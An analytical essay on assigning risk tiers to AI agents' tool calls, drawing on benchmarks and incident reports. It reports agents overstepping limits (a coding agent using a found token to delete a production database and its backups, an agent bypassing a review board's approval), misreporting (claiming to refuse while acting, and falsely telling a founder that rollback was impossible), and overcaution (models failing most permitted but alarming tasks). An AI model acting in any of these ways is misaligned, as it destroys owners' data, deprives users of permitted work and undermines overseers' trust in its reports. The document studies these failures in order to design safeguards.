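More than half of the reduction in damage came from limiting the model to five kinds of repair, before anyone estimated reach. The rest came with a person reviewing 35% of the repairs, and no other method in the test had human help. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but it raised the share of repairs sent to people from 5% to 80% and lowered recovery from 94% to 65%. A fairer test would send the same share of repairs to people at random. The language model was roughly as capable as GPT-4, so a current model acting directly might do less damage.

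Cai and colleagues don't compare each repair's predicted score with the degradation that followed, so their results can't show whether a repair scored 0.34 does more harm than one scored 0.19. They acknowledge that their method assumes a complete graph, which a fast-changing system may not have.

### Learning from past damage

Companies can also estimate risk from their own history. *Learning from Change* (2026) describes models at the bank ING that use past IT changes to score how likely a new one is to cause a high-priority incident. A person still approves every change, with the score as extra evidence. The score does not estimate how many systems an incident would affect.

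History is least useful for predicting the effects of a change. In an example from *CTE-Bench* (2026), someone alters one character in a program, and a model has to predict the program's responses to 40 later calls. A model that assumes the program behaves as before would get 34 of them right, or 85%, but would miss all six that the change affects. The altered program rejects three of those six calls, and the other three get different responses only because the rejections left its counters at different values.

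Records of past incidents may also be wrong about the cause. Edge Delta, a software vendor, gave 34 models the logs, measurements and dependency graphs from 17 simulated failures and tested whether they could work out how each failure had spread. The best pass rate in October 2026 was 65%. If models make this many mistakes when tracing a failure afterwards, a forecasting model trained on their explanations will repeat those mistakes.

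A more direct approach is to compare the state of a system before and after an agent acts. DamageFlow, the benchmark introduced in *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, does this in test versions of email, document stores, code repositories and tool registries while attackers try to mislead the agent. Its Blast Radius Score rates unauthorised effects by the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far the effect spreads and how hard recovery is. In an 80-scenario pilot, two agents had the same attack-success rate, 20%, but their damage scores differed 89-fold.

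Despite its name, the score combines blast radius with severity and recovery, so the 89-fold gap doesn't mean that one agent affected 89 times as many records. The size of the ratio also depends on how the components are combined. If each were rated from 1 to 10, adding the four ratings could make one effect look at most ten times as bad as another, while multiplying them could make it look 10,000 times as bad. The score comes too late to stop a call, but developers could use the same before-and-after comparison to check their forecasts.

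### Hidden dependencies

Few studies compare predicted reach with actual reach. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Software World Models*, which covers changes that a coding agent makes to one program in a larger system. They define a change's "blast set" as the components it breaks, predict that set, then run the system to check the prediction. Every change passes the altered program's own tests, so the agent sees no sign of trouble.

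They score predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted failures that happen) and recall (the share of actual failures that were predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If five components break and a method names six, three of them correctly, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.55.

In a test on 90 changes to simulated systems, predicting that a change would affect everything connected to it in the dependency graph scored 0.431. A small language model trained on the results of earlier changes averaged 0.571. The graph method did better when the graph included the relevant link, and the model did better when the link was missing. Neither was good at finding failures that spread through missing links; the graph method scored 0.189 and the model 0.304.

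Missing links in the graph accounted for 34.8% of the broken components, so tracing the graph more carefully could not have found those components. Su and colleagues also prove that any method using only the graph and the proposed change has a minimum error. Two systems with identical graphs can respond differently to the same change, for example if one program tolerates a missing product and the other crashes, but the method has to make the same prediction for both. If such programs crash half the time, the best forecast is 50%, and its average squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. More training can't reduce that error, but information from outside the graph can.

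Running a test can also work better than forecasting. In a planning exercise that penalized broken components, preventive fixes and checks, plans based on the trained model scored 0.757 and plans based on the graph scored 0.685. Checking every component first scored 0.826, or 0.780 when the penalty for each check was doubled. Where a company can test a change cheaply on a copy of its systems, it should probably do so instead of relying on a forecast, but it can't test a customer's reaction to an email this way.

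### Automation that a call sets off

Some consequences come from rules that run automatically after a change. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage IT requests and equipment. In one example, an agent assigns an employee a device that brings their total above three. A hidden rule lowers the employee's security clearance, and another rule then takes away devices that require the higher clearance. The agent receives only a message that the assignment succeeded.

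Such cascades can be large. In one logged case, updating a single incident ticket created 78 entries and modified ten others, across four tables, so counting only the update's target would have greatly underestimated its reach.

Gupta and colleagues asked models to predict these logged changes and scored them by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total number of distinct changes that were predicted, logged or both. A model that predicted ten changes for the ticket and got eight of the 88 logged changes right would score 8 / (10 + 88 − 8), or about 9%. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all scored below 30%.

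That figure probably understates how well the models predicted reach. A prediction counted only if the table, column, old value and new value were all exactly right, and 73.5% of errors involved confusing a name with an internal identifier. A model could therefore name the right employee and still get no credit. But the models also left out whole groups of side effects, which is a more serious failure for estimating reach. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may reason better, but they can't reliably predict the effect of a company's private rule without information about it.

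Showing agents the log after each step raised the share of tasks they completed without breaking a constraint from 2–8% to 14–30%. The log lets an agent adjust its next step, but only after the first cascade has happened. A company could also use old logs to find which calls usually set off other changes, and raise those calls' tiers.

### Shared resources taken for private ones

An agent can know exactly what it will change and still be wrong about who depends on it. Anthropic lists this mistake among the main reasons for dangerous actions: the agent thinks a resource is only for testing when others share it, or thinks a branch is its own when it isn't. If the office agent deletes a "test" copy of the product database that the web agency also uses, it may count the deleted records correctly but underestimate how many people are affected.

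An agent can complete its task and still act beyond its intended reach. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of office work, agents caused unauthorised side effects in 12.8% of successful runs. The rate was about twice as high for tasks with dependent records or several connected tools as for tasks with independent records.

The company has to record who uses each resource, because better prediction won't make up for a missing ownership record. Until that record exists, it is safer to assume that a resource is shared.

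### Small calls that add up

Suppose a rule requires approval for any deletion of more than 50 products. The agent can still delete all 120 without approval by making 120 calls, each with a reach of one. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid the rule, because many agents handle records one at a time.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a running total. Each resource has a fixed blast-radius value between 0 and 1, each agent has a ceiling, and every action uses up part of it. An agent can touch a resource only if

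the resource's value ≤ the ceiling − the amount already used

Suppose the ceiling is 1, each product has a value of 0.01 and the customer database has a value of 0.3. After 80 deletions, the agent has 0.2 left and can no longer touch the customer database. After 100, it can't delete any more products. Handing the remaining work to a second agent doesn't help, because a helper can never have a larger reach than the agent that appointed it.

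The total is only as accurate as the fixed values it adds up, and a low ceiling would also stop a legitimate clean-up partway. The total also doesn't show that a combination of actions, such as leaking a file and then deleting it, is worse than its parts. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, three leading models graded recorded runs, and all three rated every such chain as only a leak, though there were few to grade.

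Some agent actions have a combined effect that no one company can see. Stein warns that agents making ordinary phone calls could flood emergency lines, and that many agents withdrawing money at once could cause "agent bank runs". Each withdrawal might be within the customer's limit, and only the bank, or someone watching several banks, could see the combined effect.

### Worst-case reach and expected reach

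A list of permissions measures worst-case reach, while GuardedAct's formula measures expected reach. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) shows that the choice between these measures can change which design looks safer in systems that divide access among several credentials.

Suppose a company has 10,000 customer records. It can use one credential that opens all of them or ten that each open 1,000. Each credential has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year.

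| Design | Expected records exposed per year | Most records exposed by one theft |
|---|---|---|
| One credential | 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 | 10,000 |
| Ten credentials | 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100 | 1,000 |

Splitting the credentials doesn't change the expected reach, because thefts become smaller but more frequent. It does cut the worst-case reach of a single theft by 90%, so a company that could survive losing 1,000 records but not 10,000 should prefer split credentials.

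Worst-case reach is the better basis for granting permissions and for actions whose damage the company couldn't absorb. It also suits situations where an attacker may choose the target. Estimating it requires a complete account of what the agent can affect, directly and through other systems, but no probabilities. If that account has gaps, the true worst case may be larger than the estimate.

Expected reach is more useful than worst-case reach for frequent, recoverable actions and for choosing between ways to do a job. If two repairs would both fix the web shop and either could take down the whole site, their worst cases are equal, so the company can only use the probabilities to decide which to try first. The estimate is most credible when the company has checked earlier forecasts against what broke.

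A developer can use both measures for the product clean-up. The agent's credentials should give it access to the product table but not to the 40,000 customer records it doesn't need. Within that limit, a count of 120 products and a trial run on a copy of the shop are probably enough to set the tier. If the agent can't run a trial and nobody knows what else reads the table, the deletion could affect more than the 120 products and should go in a higher tier.

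## When the same action carries different stakes

Suppose the office agent runs a command that deletes every order placed before January. If the command runs on a test database of invented customers, anyone can reload the orders, but if it runs on the live database, the company loses its sales records. *AURA-Eval* contains a similar pair of cases, in which a user has told an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. At that time, the computer is running a video editor in one case and a patient monitor in intensive care in the other.

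A fixed tier for "shut down" that suits an idle laptop is too low for a hospital. Someone who favours fixed tiers can choose a high one to protect patients and accept needless prompts about laptops. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends largely on how well an agent, or the software around it, can tell such settings apart.

### Changing one condition at a time

*AURA-Eval* tests whether models notice a change of setting. It uses 157 recorded agent runs from R-Judge, an older benchmark. In these runs, the danger came from ordinary use, not from an attacker. *AURA-Eval* cuts each recording just before a risky decision and, where the scenario allows, makes one of six conditions worse.

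| Condition | Milder | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | The message contains a scheduling error | The message contains leaked passwords |
| Scale | One recipient | All employees |
| Susceptibility of the target | An adult who knows computers | A child |
| System dependency | A personal draft | An email template the whole company uses |
| Oversight | The system asks for confirmation | The action runs without review |
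| Reversibility | A deleted file that the system keeps for a while | Confidential information on a public page |

Further variations, such as vaguer requests, brought the total to 1,249 items. Twenty models wrote the agent's next thought and action for each. The test therefore measures single decisions, not the damage an agent would do over a whole task.

A panel of three language models decided by majority vote whether each action was safe. To check this method, people labelled 84 of the actions. A larger panel of five models matched the human labels on 78.6% of these actions, and on 97.4% of those where all five models agreed. Across all the labels the researchers checked, the three-model panel was about as accurate as the five-model panel. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the main results are much larger.

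In about half of the items, the agent could do what the user requested without causing the harm. In the others it could not, so it should have refused, asked the user or suggested something else. For example, an agent can safely email the public address of a cryptocurrency account, but emailing the private key gives the recipient control of the account.

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way existed | Unsafe actions when none existed |
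|---|---|---|
| Five frontier models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Ten general open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |
| Five safety-tuned models | 13.0–17.9% | 36.1–77.1% |

The frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, usually found a safe way to do the task when one existed, and flat refusals made up less than 3% of their safe responses on those items. They were much worse at stopping when the request itself was the problem.

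Among the items with no safe way, unsafe actions were most common when the researchers had removed oversight (60% on average) or increased the scale (57%). Reversibility ranked below both. The rates were lower for vulnerable targets (41%) and more intense harm (38%), perhaps because models detect an obvious danger more easily than a missing safeguard. In one set of shutdown scenarios, the agent adapted to the stakes by waiting when a database migration was half finished, but it still clicked "Shutdown anyway" despite a warning that the video editor would lose data.

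The effect of oversight is clearest in cases where a model had acted safely in the original scenario. Across nine models, 45 of 86 such cases (52.3%) turned unsafe when the researchers removed the check on the action, compared with 14 of 78 (17.9%) when they increased the scale. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on another try, but chance is unlikely to explain a rate almost three times as high for oversight as for scale. The overall figure depends on the choice of models. Among the four frontier models, 16 of 44 cases (36%) turned unsafe. The comparison leaves out reversibility, so it is unclear how many safe responses would change if a recoverable deletion became permanent.

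One of the oversight scenarios also shows how hard it is to change a single condition. A user wants to send a marketing agency a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. In the original, the user asks the agent to check the file for sensitive data first, and eight of the nine models withheld it. In the altered version, the user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and is then unavailable. All nine models sent the file, which the benchmark counts as unsafe. But the altered version adds the user's consent as well as removing oversight, so on the authorisation view some of the models may have done what they were told.

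A fixed rule that refers every disclosure to a person would have stopped the file both times, which none of the nine models did. The models' stated reasoning also gives little support for letting a model set the tier from context. In 77% of the unsafe responses to changes in scale or oversight, the model showed no sign of concern about the situation. In another 22%, it named the risk and went ahead.

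### Alarming tasks that are permitted

Models can also overestimate an action's risk because it sounds dangerous. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separates how an action looks from whether it is permitted by including four versions of each of 1,000 tasks. The four versions use the same tools and similar steps. One is plainly harmless and one is plainly harmful. The two harder versions are one that looks alarming but is permitted and one that looks routine but is forbidden.

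| Model | Alarming but permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking but forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 almost never did anything forbidden, but it failed to complete seven in ten of the alarming tasks it was permitted to do. Results from the two Qwen models suggest a direct trade-off between caution and usefulness. Kimi K3's results weaken that explanation, because it was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the forbidden tasks and completed twice as many of the permitted ones.

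Better use of the setting can reduce both errors. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite the agent's reasoning before each action, based on what the tools had returned so far. Across ten configurations, completion of the alarming tasks rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on the forbidden ones rose by 5.4. GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the alarming tasks, up from 28.7%, with no loss of safety on the forbidden ones. But its safety score over all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so the rewriting also made it too permissive in some cases.

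These tasks started from harmful requests, including cybercrime, so an office agent would probably fail far fewer permitted tasks than the table suggests.

### Acting before checking

A tier that depends on the setting is reliable only if the information about the setting is accurate. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, and the agent looks up a different charge for the same amount. The refund it then issues may happen to be correct, but the agent has read nothing that confirms it.

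Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) test for this in *From Evidence to Action* with SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 of them, the agent only has to say whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the rest, it has to find the facts itself, then act or hold back. Ordinary software checks whether each required fact was on record, for the right customer or item, before the agent acted.

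The ten combinations of model and agent software correctly judged 77.9% to 97.7% of the proposed actions. When they had to investigate and then take one action, they succeeded in only 31.3% to 61.1% of cases. In 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where an agent tried to act, it did so before it had all the required facts. Once they had all the facts, nine of the ten combinations carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time.

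Under this strict scoring, a correct refund counts as a failure if the agent skipped a check, so the failure rates don't measure how often agents caused harm. They do show that an agent's decision to act is poor evidence that the action is safe in its setting. In another experiment, with three agents, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable, and the agents still acted in about half of the runs. Software that assigns tiers should therefore look up the decisive facts itself rather than infer them from the agent's confidence.

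### Damage that appears only sometimes

One clean trial is weak evidence that an action is safe, yet developers often assign a tier after trying an action out. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 customer-service and IT tasks, for a total of 2,128 runs, and measured damage by comparing the database before and after each run. No model caused damage on every run of any task. In the development tests, 13 pairings of model and task produced damage, and a single run would have missed it 80% of the time on average. For models held back for a separate test, the figure was 57.5%, but that covers only five pairings, fewer than the minimum of eight Khurdi had set.

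The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on just one task, in five of 32 runs, or about 16%. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing the problem at least once in *n* runs is

1 − 0.84^*n*

A tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. An agent that did the task once a day would have a 97% chance of causing damage within a month of 20 working days.

In the task, an IT change needed approval from a review board. Khurdi labels the tool that updates the change record as reversible, since anyone can set the field back. Using the tool is routine after the board has approved the change, but using it earlier bypasses the board. Khurdi counts the earlier use as irreversible because resetting the field does not supply the missing approval. A company might disagree if nobody had acted on the record before the field was reset, but either way the tool's label does not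 distinguish between the two uses.

Models from one family made this change while stating that they had refused. A judge that read only their responses would have recorded a safe refusal. Any benchmark that scores written responses instead of changes to a real system has the same limitation.

### A live database used as a disposable one

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to the live database of a personal website. The developer reports in a Reddit post, partly reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), that the agent "wiped my entire database" within ten minutes.

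*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) gives the technical details. Its title, which means "The database is destroyed. I am to blame," quotes the agent's message to the developer. The developer had allowed the agent to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structures, and ran its "migrate diff" command, which compares two versions of a structure. For the comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow database", a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds. The agent supplied the live database's address as the shadow database.

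Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. It rebuilt the structure from outdated files, so two tables missing from those files were not recreated. The developer later recovered or recreated most of the content from backups and other sources.

Someone labelling this command by its name would probably call it read-only, since "diff" means a comparison. A rule that looked for words such as "drop" or "delete" would have let it through too. A check on the arguments could have caught it by comparing the shadow database's address with the live one, provided someone had recorded which address was live. Antipov reports advice to require confirmation for every "prisma migrate" command. That would also have worked, but it would have required confirmation before each harmless comparison as well.

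The answer is less certain under the authorisation view. The developer had allowed repairs in general terms, which hardly amounts to asking for a reset. But a reviewer would first have had to recognise that a comparison could cause a reset.

### Five kinds of misclassification

The benchmarks and incidents point to five ways of getting an action's tier wrong.

| Error | How the office agent might make it | The fact that would correct the tier |
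|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | It deletes a folder called "old", which holds this year's contracts | What the folder contains |
| Wrong environment | It runs a test clean-up on the live web shop | Which system the address leads to |
| Missing scale | It changes one customer's discount with a command that matches every customer | How many records the command selects |
| Harmless steps that combine | It copies the customer list into a folder, then opens the folder to a supplier who needs a brochure | What earlier steps put there |
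| Over-rating an alarming but permitted act | It refuses to delete "all patient records" from invented training data | Whose data it is, and who approved the deletion |

When an agent deletes the wrong target, that target can be very large. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. Another Tom's Hardware article, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, attributes the loss to a variable collision in the test.

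The July case and the loss at PocketOS, a start-up, were both errors about the environment. According to Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, the PocketOS team asked an agent to fix a minor problem in a staging environment (a copy used for testing), and the agent wiped the production database.

Failing to account for scale may explain a case on Google's developer forum. *Critical Bug Report* describes a user who was trying to regain administrator access to an app using Google's Antigravity agent and found the whole database empty. According to the agent's explanation, it had tried to reset one password and deleted every table in the process, but that explanation may be wrong.

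Harm caused by several steps together is harder to find in incident reports because no single call looks like the cause. The web searches in *MosaicLeaks* are an example from a controlled test. Detecting such cases requires session tracking like Waghmare and Sufi's.

Incident reports can't show how common these errors are. People post about a deleted database but seldom about an agent that asked permission to rename a file, so almost all public accounts describe agents under-rating the stakes. *AgentBoundary* suggests that over-rating them may be common too.

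### What cautious defaults cost

Defenders of fixed labels reply that each action should get the tier it would need in the worst plausible setting, as MCP's defaults do for unlabelled tools. If every shutdown needs approval, an agent that fails to recognise a patient monitor still has to ask before shutting it down.

The reply is sound as long as whoever writes the label can foresee the worst setting in which the action could run. The Prisma command shows how easily someone could miss it. When hints were converted into tiers, 33 of 481 tools landed in a lower tier than in Waghmare and Sufi's registry. A cautious default also protects only people who keep it, and the developer in the July case had let the agent run commands unattended.

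Basing an action's tier on the worst setting produces more needless prompts when that setting is rare. Suppose the office agent makes 200 deletions a week, 196 of them on test data. A tier set for the live database produces a prompt for all 200, though only four need it. By the end of the week, the person approving them may be no more attentive than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

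Suppose instead that software recognises most live deletions and sends only those to a person. It will miss some. If it missed 17% of the dangerous ones, as auto mode's classifier did with overreaching actions, and the person refused a share *q* of those that arrived, this arrangement would stop more of them than the cautious default when

0.83 × *q* > 0.136, or *q* > 16.4%

The person would need to be only slightly more attentive with four prompts a week than with 200. Both inputs come from other tasks, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. The cautious default is better when the number of prompts doesn't affect how many dangerous deletions the reviewer catches. A reviewer who always catches 90% would stop 90% under the default, but only 75% if the software chose what to send. A hospital that shuts down a few computers a month should probably ask every time.

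Extra caution can also reduce how much useful work an agent completes. In a further test with *AgentBoundary*, Yang and colleagues added GuardAgent, a program that checks tool calls, to GPT-5.5. Safe handling of forbidden tasks rose from 99.5% to 99.9%, but completion of permitted tasks fell from 28.7% to 18.2%.

A company can often avoid the choice by using one tool that reaches only the test database and another that reaches only the live one. Each tool can then have a fixed tier that is right for every ordinary deletion. An agent with credentials for the test database alone could not have emptied the developer's live tables, whatever address it supplied. This doesn't work for the midnight shutdown, because the programs running on a computer change from one night to the next. The software has to list those programs just before the call, and keep the action in the highest tier if it can't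 identify all of them.

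## Whether destroying the means of recovery deserves the highest tier

A developer may let an agent edit a file unattended because someone has saved a copy. If the agent deletes that copy, it harms nobody at the time, but later mistakes in the file can't be undone. The argument for the highest tier is that destroying a means of recovery should count as severely as the damage it makes permanent.

### The same price change on Monday and Wednesday

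Suppose the office agent's company keeps its web shop's prices in a database, and the only backup is a copy from Sunday night.

1. On Monday, the agent sets all 9,000 prices to zero by mistake. A colleague loads the backup, and the old prices return. The change was restorable.
2. On Tuesday, the agent deletes the backup to free up disk space. The shop works as before, and no customer notices.
3. On Wednesday, the agent repeats Monday's mistake with exactly the same command. Nobody has a record of the old prices, so the change is irreversible.

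A developer who looks only at direct damage will rate Tuesday's deletion as harmless, because the harm appears in later calls. In the earlier example based on Nagaraj and Lee's formula, losing every means of repair would add about $6,500 to the session's expected harm, and a score for the deletion alone would include none of it.

Backups are not the only means of recovery that an agent can destroy.

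| Means of recovery | How the office agent might destroy it | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | It empties the backup folder to free up space | The earlier state of the data |
| Version history | It replaces a project's history with one clean version | Older versions, though the current files look the same |
| Encryption key | It deletes a key that looks unused | Everything that only this key can decrypt |
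| Last administrator's access | It closes the account of someone who has left | The power to load a backup or restore permissions |
| Logs | It clears out old log files | The list of records that a mistake changed |
| Emergency stop | It disables a robot arm's stop button to clear a recurring fault | The chance to halt the arm before it hurts someone |

An emergency stop prevents harm rather than repairing it, but it belongs in the table because nobody can reverse a serious injury afterwards.

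Some actions that destroy the means of recovery have names that sound safe. On Railway, a cloud hosting service, restoring a backup deletes any newer backups. An agent that restores Monday's backup to fix Friday's mistake would also delete the backups from Tuesday to Thursday. Railway reduces the danger by holding the restoration for review and keeping the previous storage volume.

Existing schemes cover parts of this class. Hsu and colleagues call changes to access or infrastructure "risk-amplifying", and Anthropic's auto mode by default blocks an agent from switching off logs.

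### What happened at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the agent ran into a login problem in the staging environment and tried to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the delete command directly to Railway.

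Crane wrote the post about a day later, before anyone had recovered the data. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, came after the recovery, and the two accounts differ on important points.

| Question | Crane, before the recovery | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential did the agent use? | A token made for adding and removing web domains | A token with access to the whole account, the broadest of four kinds |
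| Where were the backups? | In the same volume as the data, so they went with it | The customer's backups looked unavailable after the deletion, but Railway also keeps disaster backups off-site |
| What came back? | A three-month-old backup, plus bookings rebuilt from payment records, calendars and emails | All the data |

The accounts of the token are compatible. Crane made it for one small job, but it allowed far more than the job needed. He complained that nobody could limit what a Railway token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the set-up process did not make that option obvious.

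The location of the backups is less clear. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, and that Railway has since started delaying the deletion of backups as well. Abdelwahab does not say in the post whether the recovered data came from those backups or from the off-site copies.

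Railway almost certainly recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April announcing the recovery. Yet the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports the loss of all backups and "significant data loss". Someone compiling statistics from such summaries would record the loss as permanent, even though the founder had already said the data was recovered.

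PocketOS could not have counted on getting its data back. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Earlier that month, a customer had asked for any copy of a lost volume, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API (the interface for other software) was immediate and permanent. The reply in *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume* was that Railway did not offer data recovery for "user-initiated actions". An off-site copy existed, but customers had no right to have it restored. The deletion was therefore hard to reverse, and recovering the data could not undo the Saturday that the rental firms had spent serving customers without records.

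The agent deleted the data and the customer's backups in one call, rather than deleting a backup first and making a mistake later. Most schemes would have put that call in the top tier anyway, so the case supports a narrower claim than the argument about backups. A company that had rated volume deletion as restorable because backups existed would have been wrong, since the same command could delete both.

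### A lost television season and a false report about rollback

TV4's investigation into the deletion of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, blamed human error and found that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet had cited unnamed sources who blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished edit weeks before the premiere. Its report put the loss at many hundred days of work (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). TV4, the broadcaster, disputed the agent's role before the investigation's findings, and *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) quotes its programme director, Mia Lindqvist: "the big problem is that their backup didn't work".

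Only the unnamed sources attribute the deletion to an agent, so the case should not count as an agent incident, but it is still useful for classification. The raw footage survived, so editors can remake the series from it, but TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027. Anyone who checked only that a backup existed would have rated the deletion as restorable, even though it was hard to reverse.

The opposite mistake happened at Replit, a service that builds software from a user's instructions in chat. In July 2025, its agent deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders, including 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. The agent then told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", Lemkin wrote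 in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

SaaStr attributes the error partly to the fact that the agent lacked access to Replit's rollback documentation. The Stack (2025) quotes what appears to be that documentation, which lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. According to NDTV (2025), Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and pointed to one-click restoration from backups. The company also gave the agent access to the documentation. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can now restore a production database to an earlier moment, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

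If Lemkin had believed the agent until the undo window closed, the false statement would have done as much harm as deleting the backup. No tier could have stopped the statement, because a chat message is not a tool call. The case is another reason why the software that assigns tiers should check the recovery path itself.

In none of these incidents does an agent delete a backup that someone needs later, as in the price example. That sequence may be rare, or people may seldom report it because an owner who never needs a backup may never learn that it was deleted.

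### Waiting periods, soft delete and purge protection

Cloud providers already treat deleting encryption keys as a special case. Destroying one key can make a huge archive unreadable without altering any of its files. AWS calls deleting a key "destructive and potentially dangerous" and says it is irreversible.

AWS therefore makes customers wait 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key. They choose the length of the wait, and a warning screen shows when the key was last used, according to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*. The default is 30 days. Customers can cancel the deletion until the period ends, according to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*. Deletion also requires its own permission, and a company can enforce a minimum wait. AWS recommends that customers who are unsure disable the key instead, because they can switch it back on. For keys that protect payments, AWS sets the wait at 3 to 180 days.

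The wait also tests whether anything still depends on the key. Nobody can use a key that is pending deletion, so a program that needs it will fail while the customer can still cancel the deletion. But a key that protects only a yearly archive may cause no failure within 30 days.

Microsoft's key storage service separates deleting a key from destroying it. Deleted keys stay recoverable for 7 to 90 days (90 by default), and customers cannot switch off this "soft delete" once it is on. Someone with enough permission might still destroy, or purge, the deleted keys early. A setting called purge protection prevents that, although Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview* notes that it is off by default. Once a customer turns it on, neither administrators nor Microsoft can override it. A security checklist in Tenable's *8.3.5 Ensure 'Purge protection' is set to 'Enabled'* calls for customers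 to use it.

Purge protection would still work even if an agent found an administrator's credentials. An approval rule built into the agent's own tools might not, because the agent could bypass those tools, as the agent at PocketOS did with the ones Railway had designed for agents.

On 1 May 2026, Railway (2026) announced that its API now kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. The change lowered the tier of the API's delete command, although the command's name and arguments stayed the same. It does not cover every way of losing data. A reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) distinguishes deleting a volume, which starts the 48 hours, from wiping it. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had lost the tables inside a database, and the accepted answer called this a very different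 scenario from PocketOS.

Forty-eight hours is plenty for a deleted live database, because people notice within minutes that it is gone. It is much less useful for a deleted backup, because people may not notice the loss until they need the backup.

These safeguards are good evidence that experienced providers consider destroying the means of recovery unusually dangerous. But the main safeguard is a delay, which makes the act reversible for a while, so a developer has to work out which step is now irreversible. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days unless someone empties it. An agent could safely delete items there unattended but would need approval to empty the trash. AWS destroys a key when the waiting period ends, without a second command, so someone has to approve the deletion when the agent schedules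 it or check it before the deadline.

### Why deleting a backup is often routine

Most backups are deleted because they are old. Railway's *Backups* lists daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for 27 and monthly ones kept for 89. A company that used all three schedules for one database would discard about 365 + 52 + 12 = 429 backups a year. If an agent managed them and needed approval for each deletion, approval fatigue could lead a reviewer to approve deleting the last good copy.

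Deleting a company's only backup is not always a disaster. As long as the data is still correct, the company can make another backup, so the danger depends on how long it goes without one. If there is a 1% chance each day of a mistake that only a backup could repair, and such a mistake would cost €50,000, the expected loss is €500 for each day without a backup.

| Time without a backup | Chance of at least one such mistake | Expected loss from the first mistake |
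|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | €500 |
| 10 days | 9.6% | €4,800 |
| 90 days | 59.5% | €29,800 |

Switching off the backup schedule can therefore be much worse than deleting a backup, even though it destroys no data. Shortening the backup retention period from 89 days to one is similar.

The calculation is too optimistic in two situations. First, if the data already contains an unnoticed mistake, a new backup will preserve the mistake, and only the old copy holds the correct data. Second, an attacker who deletes a backup probably plans to do damage next, so the chance of needing the backup is far above 1% a day. Ransomware gangs, for example, often destroy backups before they lock a victim's files.

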